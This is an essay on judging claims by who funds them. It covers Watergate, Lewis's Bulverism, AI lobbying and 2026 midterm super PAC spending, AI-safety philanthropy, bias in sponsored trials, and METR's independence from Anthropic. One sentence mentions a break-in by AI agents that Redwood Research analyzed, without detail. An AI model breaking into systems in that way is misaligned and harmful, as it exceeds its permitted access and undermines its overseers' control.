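# "Follow the money" as a way of judging AI labs and their critics

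## Where the maxim comes from and how it goes wrong

"Follow the money" is advice to find out who pays and who profits when looking into a scandal or a suspicious claim. The 1976 film *All the President's Men* made it famous. The film tells how *Washington Post* reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein investigated the Watergate affair. The affair began in June 1972, when police caught five men breaking into the offices of the Democratic National Committee, and ended in August 1974, when President Richard Nixon resigned. People now give the same advice on many other subjects, and in arguments about artificial intelligence it has become a common reason for disbelieving what a company, a campaigner or a critic says.

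In the film, Woodward complains to a secret source, nicknamed Deep Throat, that the story is drying up, and mentions talk of $25,000 in cash in a paper bag. The source answers, "Follow the money," but won't say where it leads. No record shows that the real source, the senior FBI official Mark Felt, ever said this. A librarian at NPR went through Woodward and Bernstein's book page by page and did not find the line. According to Media Myth Alert, a blog about false stories in journalism, it also does not appear in any of the *Post*'s Watergate articles or editorials before June 1981. The line comes from William Goldman's screenplay. Goldman could not believe he had made it up and credited Woodward, but Woodward found nothing like it in his notes and credited Goldman. Barry Popik, in *Follow the money*, quotes a 1971 newspaper article that uses the words as a Hollywood joke about pointing the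 camera at the highest-paid person on the set.

Investigators were already using similar language. Henry Petersen, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, used the phrase in 1974 at Senate hearings on whether to confirm Earl Silbert, the first Watergate prosecutor, as a US Attorney. In the book, Woodward tells Senator Sam Ervin that the key was the secret campaign cash, and that "it should all be traced".

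### One check, from a golf course to a burglar's account

The best-documented part of that tracing concerns a $25,000 gift to Nixon's re-election campaign, collected by Kenneth Dahlberg, a campaign fundraiser. Bernstein and Woodward (1972) reported on August 1 that the money had ended up in the bank account of Bernard Barker, one of the five burglars. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, then reconstructed the route in its *Audit of the Finance Committee to Re-Elect the President* (1972). The table combines the two accounts.

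| Date in 1972 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | Dwayne Andreas, a business executive, hands Dahlberg $25,000 in cash at a golf course near Miami | Dahlberg's word |
| April 10 | Dahlberg turns the cash into a cashier's check in his own name | Dahlberg's word, and a copy of the check |
| April 11 | Dahlberg gives the check to Maurice Stans, the campaign's finance chairman, who passes it to the treasurer, Hugh Sloan | The word of Dahlberg and Stans |
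| Soon after | Sloan gives it to the finance committee's lawyer, G. Gordon Liddy, to turn back into cash | Sloan's word; Liddy refused to talk |
| April 20 | The check reaches the account of Barker's firm in Miami, along with four checks from a Mexican bank worth $89,000 | Bank records |
| April 24 to May 8 | $114,000, the sum of the five checks, leaves the account in three withdrawals | Records that the *Post* obtained |
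| Mid-May | Liddy brings Sloan cash for the five checks, about $2,500 short | Sloan's word |
| June 17 | Police arrest the burglars, who have about 53 hundred-dollar bills from Barker's account | Prosecutors' statements in court |

The auditors distinguished documents from what people told them, and reported finding no record of what happened to the check between Stans and the Miami bank. The evidence was stronger at both ends of the trail. Stephen Lee Law's *Follow the Money*, a lawyer's chronology of the case, explains that the bills were new and in sequence, so investigators could use the serial numbers to match many of them to Barker's withdrawals.

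Even without a bank record, people could see that Nixon's campaign might gain from bugging its opponents. The former Democratic chairman Lawrence O'Brien had already sued the campaign for $1 million and spoken of "a developing clear line to the White House". But the CIA was also a suspect, because Barker and another of the burglars had worked for it. In the Nixon Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*, from six days after the arrests, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, tells the president that the FBI agents on the case are now convinced it was "a CIA thing". So trained investigators were leaning towards the wrong culprit even with the burglars in custody. The check showed them that a campaign contribution had gone into a burglar's account, which was true whatever anyone believed about motives. Anyone who held that the campaign had nothing to do with the burglars now had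 to explain how the money got there.

The money trail did not lead to an order for the burglary. In Senate testimony held on film by the WPA Film Library, Sloan said he got back about $112,000 of the $114,000. By his account, most of the money had therefore passed through Barker's bank and been returned, and he had separately paid Liddy $199,000. The bank records do not show whose dollars paid for the break-in. Time's *The Watergate Report* noted that the auditors did not address who had directed it.

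Media Myth Alert holds that the advice to "follow the money" would never have led Woodward to Nixon, who fell because he obstructed justice and his own tapes proved it. It is right about the proof. According to the Miller Center's *Smoking Gun*, the release of the June 23 transcript turned large numbers of Republicans in Congress against him. But the transcript also shows that the money was more than a side issue. Haldeman raises the break-in because the FBI has "been able to trace the money". He names Dahlberg and Barker, and he proposes that the CIA tell the FBI to stay out of it. Nixon agrees, so his obstruction was in large part an attempt to stop the FBI from tracing the Dahlberg check.

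Barry Sussman, the *Post*'s Watergate editor, thinks the cover-up was as likely as not to have held without the August 1 story, which set off three inquiries. He says in *Kenneth Dahlberg's role in Watergate* (2011) that there is no way to prove this. He also recalls that the paper got the check from an investigator in Miami, not from Deep Throat.

### Three claims that the maxim runs together

Call whatever a speaker stands to gain or lose, in money or position, if people believe a claim, the speaker's *interest*. Someone who says "follow the money" about a disputed statement is usually asserting three things at once:

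- money changed hands, or the speaker stands to gain;
- the money, or the hope of it, influenced what the speaker said or did;
- what the speaker said is false.

Each of these needs its own evidence, and people often produce evidence for one and help themselves to the other two.

Payments and gains are the easy part, at least in principle. They leave traces in ledgers, contracts, share registers and public filings.

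Influence is harder to show, because money and opinion can line up without the money having caused the opinion. A donor may pick people who already agree with him. His money then explains why they have an office and a press officer, but not why they hold their views. Good evidence of influence would be an instruction, a change of position after the payment, or a comparison with similar people who got nothing. Watergate is an unusually clear case because Nixon was recorded discussing what the money was for. NPR recounts that Liddy, his fellow plotter Howard Hunt and the five burglars received more than $200,000 in hush money. On a tape of March 21, 1973, which Sussman describes in The Watergate Story's *Watergate, 25 Years Later* (2013), the White House lawyer John Dean discourages Nixon from paying for Hunt's silence, and Nixon replies, "God damn it, get the money!"

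Whether a statement is false depends on the facts of the matter, as the auditors' report illustrates. A new law required campaigns to record and report their donors from April 7, 1972. The campaign's finance committee said the $25,000 gift was complete on April 5, when the donor, Andreas, left the cash in a hotel safe deposit box in Dahlberg's name. The committee had a clear interest in saying so, since a gift made on April 5 needed no disclosure. The General Accounting Office's auditors looked for proof that Andreas had given up control of the cash before April 7, rather than arguing from the committee's interest. The committee provided none, and the auditors then learned from Dahlberg that Andreas had handed him the money on April 9. They concluded that the law covered the gift.

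Stans said the four Mexican checks had also come in before the deadline, and the committee had the same reason to want that believed. This time the auditors accepted the claim. The checks were dated April 4, Sloan said he had received them on April 5, and no evidence pointed to a later delivery. An investigator who reasoned from motive alone would have had to treat this claim the same way as the earlier one, which failed.

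### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, called the habit of skipping this work *Bulverism*. He published a short essay on it in the magazine *Time and Tide* in 1941 and expanded it for *The Socratic Digest* in 1944. The name comes from its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovers the habit at the age of five while listening to his parents argue. His father insists that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he doesn't need to refute anybody, because he can just assume that the other person is wrong and then explain how he came to be so silly.

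The father is right about the triangle. He may be saying it because he is a man who likes to lecture his wife on geometry, but his motive doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

Lewis's rule is that you must show that a man is wrong before you explain why he is wrong. In his example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank, and you suspect wishful thinking. To find out whether he has the money, you have to check his arithmetic, not study his psychology. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake.

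Leadership University's *C. S. Lewis Among the Postmodernists* describes how Lewis criticized the Freudians and Marxists of his day, who explained religious belief by hidden complexes or class position. Part of his complaint was that anyone can use this kind of argument. A believer can attribute a Freudian's unbelief to a hidden wish as easily as the Freudian can attribute belief to one, and neither learns anything about God by doing so.

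Logicians have terms for two fallacies related to Bulverism. The *genetic fallacy* is judging a claim solely by where it came from. The *appeal to motive* is attacking a claim by questioning why someone makes it, often showing only that a motive is possible. A Bulverist also assumes from the start that the claim is false, and offers a story about motives instead of a reason.

### When the speaker's interest does matter

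Taken too broadly, Lewis's rule would forbid a good deal of common sense. His bank example works because you can open the books and redo the sum. If the man wanted a loan from you and told you his balance but kept the books shut, you would have only his word, and it would be foolish to ignore the fact that he wants a loan.

The difference is between an argument and testimony. Someone who gives an argument sets out reasons, and those reasons are as good or as bad whoever sets them out. Someone who testifies asks to be believed about what he saw, did or measured. The listener's only ground for belief is trust in the speaker, so whatever weakens the trust weakens the ground. When Jeb Magruder, the deputy director of Nixon's campaign, told the *Post* it was "absolutely untrue" that he had received money from a secret campaign fund, as Bernstein and Woodward reported, he offered nothing that a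 reader could check, and he had every reason to deny it. A reader could fairly refuse to treat the denial as settling the matter. The reader could not fairly treat Magruder's interest as proof that he took the cash. (How large the discount should be is a question of probabilities, and it has an answer of sorts.)

A person's interests can also make their testimony more credible. Sussman has an obvious stake in the importance of a story he edited, so his view that it may have decided the affair calls for some caution. In the same article, he says that people have exaggerated the *Post*'s part in forcing Nixon out. That claim deserves more weight because it goes against his interests.

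In practice, argument and testimony come mixed. An argument may rest on a measurement that only the speaker could make, and that premise is testimony even if the logic is sound. A listener who can't follow the mathematics has to take the whole argument on trust from whoever vouches for it. It helps to ask which parts of a statement an outsider could check, because interests matter for the parts that an outsider can't.

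### The quarrel over AI

Much of what people say about AI is a mixture of this kind, and nearly everyone in the dispute has an interest that somebody else has pointed out. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have warned that their technology may carry an *existential risk*, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Some critics reply that such warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Others suspect the labs of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators serve the firms they ought to restrain, often by keeping rivals out. When labs and their investors lobby against regulation, safety campaigners accuse them of putting profit before the public. Opponents of regulation accuse the wealthy donors who fund much AI-safety work of buying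 a movement. The critics face the same charge, because some of them invest in AI companies, sell competing products or have built a reputation on doubting the technology.

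## Tracing who pays whom: lobbying, elections and safety grants

Each of these accusations starts from a payment or a shareholding, many of which anyone can look up in the United States. Different laws require these disclosures, and each set of records is incomplete.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying disclosures, filed every quarter | What a company spent on lobbying the federal government, and on which issues | Which side it took |
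| Reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Who gave to a political committee, and whom the committee paid | Who stands behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit or a company |
| Nonprofit tax returns | Income, assets and grants for one year | Anything recent, and, except for private foundations, the donors' names |
| Foundations' grant databases | The recipient, size and purpose of each grant | Whatever the funder chooses not to list |
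| Prospectuses, published before a company sells shares to the public | Large shareholders, losses, debts and major contracts | What the owners later do with their money |

A prospectus can reveal a great deal because the company is liable for false statements in it. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Its filing shows that seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). They have promised to give away most of this wealth. The same filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*).

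Some of Anthropic's suppliers are now also its shareholders. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help it pay, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Google bought about $10 billion, after which the further financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. The share purchase and the available financing therefore never totaled more than $20 billion, and adding the purchase to the original offer would count $10 billion twice.

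### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites *Financial Times* figures of $2.22 million for OpenAI and $3.53 million for Anthropic in the first half of the year, which together are less than Meta spent in the third quarter.

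The labs are catching up, however. OpenAI's first-half lobbying spending nearly doubled, and Anthropic's nearly tripled. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook Nvidia in the second quarter. A company's own report already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms file reports too, so adding the two together counts the fees twice.

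A lobbying total does not show whether a company wanted a bill passed or killed, and POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Election spending, where the sides are easier to tell apart, shows that he was wrong about the money as a whole.

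### The 2026 midterms

Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they report their donors and do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It works through two sister super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

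A complaint to the FEC by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) lists the donors: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), their firm Andreessen Horowitz ($50 million), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($12.5 million each). Another $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity brings the total to $125.1 million.

The list probably counts $50 million twice. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) also lists gifts of $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz but no separate gift from the firm, so its total for the four main donors is $75 million. Election rules attribute a partnership's gift to both the firm and its partners, so one payment can appear under three names. The network's later accounts fit the smaller total better. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that by late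 October the network's two sister super PACs had paid out $38.7 million through their main contractors and the network reported $34 million in cash. Those amounts add up to about $73 million. Double counting is the simpler explanation for the gap, though a large transfer to the network's nonprofit could also account for it.

Leading the Future's own figure is even higher. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But announced money does not always arrive. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

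Transfers within the network can also inflate spending totals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future passed $10 million to each of its two sister committees in the second quarter. Citation Needed's tracker lists American Mission as having raised $250,000 and spent $16.3 million. Nearly all of that spending was money that Leading the Future had already reported receiving and passing on, so adding up every committee's payments would count it twice.

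Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Gage puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. Because of the restriction, adding the $40 million to Public First's election spending would be wrong. But the restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that can pay for its other work out of Anthropic's gift has more of its other money left for campaigns.

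The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary. Most of that money supported him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

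Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, who lost in June to Micah Lasher. But the result hardly gave the group the policy it wanted, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### Why the published totals differ

Totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $50 million to more than $180 million. The highest comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which counts donations rather than committee spending. The table shows what each total covers.

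| Total | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $48 million | Curi | Safety groups and individual donors only, to mid-October |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | Independent spending by AI-focused super PACs on all sides, to November 6 |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, from a different tracker |
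| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, spent or not |

The $50.7 million and $72.3 million figures are compatible because the larger one also includes the general election and several smaller groups. Stan puts Leading the Future's general-election spending at about $10 million, and one of the smaller groups, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million.

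Other differences are harder to explain. Gage gives two figures for one candidate, Darline Graham in South Carolina: $3.2 million from FEC records and $4.8 million from press reports. A total can also be larger because it covers more than AI. On election night, White's *Election results* showed $112 million of super PAC money in the general election, but that page tracks the cryptocurrency industry's committees as well as AI's. None of these totals is final, because the committees' post-election reports were not due until December 3.

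Contrary to what Steinhauser said, most of the money in these races came from groups that want AI regulated. They provided $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, and the industry's side provided the other $27.9 million.

### What the results do not measure

Gage names three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future entered, and it lost all three. Public First's Democratic candidates won, and most of its Republican candidates lost. These results don't necessarily mean that voters punished one network and partly rewarded the other.

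Party explains the results better. Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom the two networks backed, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network backed them. In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat, whom Leading the Future supported, won. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so a group's record depended heavily on how many Republicans it had backed.

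The same caution applies to the night's most impressive record, the "11 for 11" of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance against the candidates they targeted. Both groups want to make AI-industry money a political liability. Both also targeted the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, who is counted twice, so they beat ten people, nine of them Republicans.

A committee can also build a long list of victories by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The success rate also depends on whether it is measured in seats or dollars. In White's count of crypto and AI money in earlier primaries, the spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of the dollars were spent on the winning side.

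Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters persuaded by either ad were responding to the candidate's stance on MAGA, not expressing an opinion on AI.

Influence may not show up in election results. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates open to regulation, told Curi he worried that politicians would keep quiet for fear of a rich opponent. The effect would then be speeches not given and bills not introduced, whether or not those politicians won. A winner may also do little for the donor. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

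### Where the records stop

A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that need not name its own. The super PAC's FEC reports can therefore be accurate without showing who originally supplied the money. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on one example, a cluster of Democratic super PACs not specifically concerned with AI. They received at least $26 million from a nonprofit that had formed only weeks earlier.

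Both sides of the AI dispute have nonprofits of this kind. Leading the Future has Build American AI, which pays for advertising and online influencers. Public First has Public First Action, and the terms of Anthropic's gift to it are public because Anthropic chose to publish them. Guardrails Alliance, which has raised $11.7 million according to Curi, splits the money between a super PAC and a nonprofit, so only some of its donors have to appear in FEC reports.

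The trail can also stop at the other end, with the people who get paid. Think Big and American Mission have sent most of their money to two Delaware companies, Lantern Production Consultants and Summit Ridge Media Group. The Campaign Legal Center found that someone registered both on October 30, 2025, that both use mail centers in Nevada as addresses, and that neither has a website. By the spring they had received over 94% of what each committee spent, for services as different as television ads, text messages and banking fees. By late October the sums had reached $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny. (The $21.3 million spent over Bores is a different sum that happens to match.)

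Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that the companies must be passing the money to established contractors, whom the law requires the committees to name. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. Nobody has ruled on the matter, because the FEC needs four commissioners to open a formal investigation or impose a penalty, and NOTUS reports that it has had fewer than that for more than a year. If the accusation is right, the arrangement hides who did the work but not who gave the money.

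### Who pays for AI-safety work

The largest funder of AI-safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011 and have supplied most of its money. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports that it has given $7 billion so far and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

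Those sums cover every cause it supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. Its gifts to work on catastrophic AI risk had passed $580 million by the time of the change of name, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They include $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when it was a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Another $36 million went in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which OpenAI later brought in to analyze a break-in by AI agents. (Whether such grants bias the people who receive them is a separate question.)

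Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, which also says that the foundation has no staff and works closely with Coefficient. Much of that $5 billion is therefore also counted in Coefficient's $7 billion, because Good Ventures pays out the money and Coefficient advises it. Good Ventures' tax returns are public but come out late. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for the 2022 tax year, for instance, covers the period up to June 2023, before most of the events in this dispute.

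The couple also have a large stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz was one of its earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* report that the investment would be worth billions when the shares began trading. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, says that in 2025 the couple moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

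So the main funder of AI-safety work has ties to Anthropic and would have more to spend if the lab succeeded. Moskovitz has nevertheless said publicly that Anthropic, and AI generally, is moving too fast for society to control.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a similar tie. He is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI labs on safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that he also led the 2021 round in which a group of investors put a total of $124 million into Anthropic. Fortune (2025) names two other large donors, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

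Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the new donors spent 10% of that a year, it would come to around $40 billion. The estimate depended on both listings going as planned, and it covers all charity, not just AI safety. Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much would reach it, since the donors at Anthropic will each decide for themselves.

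### How a large total comes about

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that the public's distrust of the technology was manufactured. He cited the tech-culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt. According to Fortune, she found that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Even if accurate, her finding identifies who paid the groups but does not show that the groups caused the distrust.

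Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map puts the total at $2.879 billion, as much as $1.9 billion more than a year earlier. New safety grants are unlikely to account for most of the rise, because Coefficient, the biggest funder, was on track to give only $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. The rest would have to come from other donors, older grants, a wider definition of safety work, or money that has not yet reached any safety group.

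Totals most easily go wrong in that last case. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Someone mapping the money carelessly could count the same shares three times, first as the $500 million transfer in 2025, then as the billions they were worth in 2026, and again as the grants the vehicle eventually pays out of them. The safest rule is to count a gift once, in the year it reaches the organization that does the work.

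A report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, gives a still larger figure. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post*'s account of the report, which says that "doomers" have already spent $5.9 billion and have another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy calls the account deceptive, and the *Post*'s own figures support the complaint, since they show that donations to candidates, political nonprofits and AI-safety organizations totaled $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. A network centered on Coefficient presumably spent much of the rest on global health and animal welfare.

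The $37.8 billion is only pledged, and donors can break their pledges or change their minds about which causes to support. Recipients may even have to return grants already paid. FTX's bankruptcy in 2022 led to clawbacks of grants from the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports.

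## How much an interest should lower trust in a claim

Knowing that someone was paid does not show how much to distrust them. The best evidence on that question comes from medicine, where most clinical trial reports list the funder, so researchers can compare results by funder.

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies. The review combines 75 papers that compare drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funders. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to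 1.51). So if 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

Lundh's team found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, and the sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who got which treatment. The flaws that standard bias checklists look for therefore don't explain the gap. A trial that tests a company's drug against a weak rival, for instance, can still pass the checklist. Some of the bias seems to enter when the paper is written, since the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). The evidence on harms was too thin to support a conclusion.

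Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies presumably prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed. The reviewers still concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favorable results. They rated the evidence as moderate quality for the findings on whether products worked and low quality for the overall conclusions.

Even if bias accounts for the whole gap, a ratio of 1.27 means that about four in five of the favorable sponsored results would have been favorable under another funder. Rejecting every sponsored result would mostly discard findings that independent researchers would also have reached.

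The pattern is more extreme among the most famous trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. (The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which doesn't mean that favorable results were about three times as common.) When nine results in ten favor the sponsor, a reader learns little from another favorable result and much more from an unfavorable one.

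### Expecting too much of self-interest

People also tend to overestimate how much money matters. The psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported five studies of this in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998). In one, students said whether they would give blood, for free or for $15, and estimated how many of their peers would. The payment raised the share who were willing by about 10 percentage points, but the students expected it to nearly double the share among their peers. In other studies, people also overestimated how strongly belonging to an affected group predicted someone's attitude to a policy.

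Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) found that people can misjudge their own motives. In four studies, people chose between procedures by asking which would bring them the best material outcome, but afterwards they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) discusses Miller's later view that the belief in self-interest is a widely accepted folk theory with a scientific veneer.

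These findings don't contradict the Cochrane review, because a student answering a question about blood donation has little at stake, while a drug company may have a fortune at stake in a trial it designs itself. But given the experiments, anyone who guesses the size of a bias from the size of a motive will probably guess too high.

### Working out the discount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how an interest should affect trust. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

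odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the statement is if the thing stated is true than if it is false.

Suppose a new AI model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. A tester with no stake warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio of a warning is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying 1/4 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, so the warning raises the chance of danger to 67%. The table adds a tester who gains from warning and one who loses by it. All the numbers are invented.

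| Tester | Warns if the model is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% | 11% |

A warning from the tester who gains by warning raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 27%, because that tester gives so many false alarms. If the same tester stays silent, the chance falls to 6%, because someone so eager to warn would probably have reported a real danger. The tester who loses by warning often keeps quiet about real dangers, so their silence is weak reassurance, but a warning from them is the strongest evidence in the table.

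An incentive to warn pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. At exactly 1, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the chance of danger stays at 20%. The warning would lower that chance only if the tester warned about safe models more often than dangerous ones, and a wish for money or attention gives no reason to do that. A reader who says "they profit from fear, so the danger isn't real" commits Bulverism by treating the warning as evidence of safety.

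Shared funding can also matter when several people say the same thing. Two independent warnings from testers with no stake would raise the chance of danger to 94%, but if the second tester only repeats the first, the chance stays at 67%. Critics who complain that many AI-safety groups share donors, friends and assumptions have a fair point, because agreement among such groups is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones.

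The table is hard to fill in for real people. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 can't go straight into it, because that figure compares sponsored studies with independent ones, rather than drugs that work with drugs that don't. For most people who speak about AI, nobody has even a figure like that. A reader can still ask what a particular interest would lead someone to publish and compare that with what they did publish.

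### METR and the Anthropic shares

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is a *third-party evaluator*, an outside organization that tests labs' models or investigates their incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs give evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Kevin Bass (2026) replied on X that METR was not a third party. He argued that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, holds Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion and funds the network of groups METR depends on. He concluded that METR could not risk hurting Anthropic and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

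The payroll claim conflicts with METR's own account of its income, which is the closest thing to a reply. METR says it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from employees of the leading labs. It names many donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Longterm Wiki puts the Audacious Project's grant at $17 million. METR's *Why donate?* says that relying on a wide range of donors keeps the group's evaluations independent.

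Bass's claim about indirect funding has more support, because some of METR's money does seem to come through intermediaries from people who invested in Anthropic. METR's list includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces $10 million to METR from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic.

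Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) uses the same tie to RAND to raise a different suspicion. It stresses that RAND gets more than half its money from the US government, and presents METR as part of a new class of partisan overseers. It also complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, a position that has no bearing on whether METR can measure what a model does.

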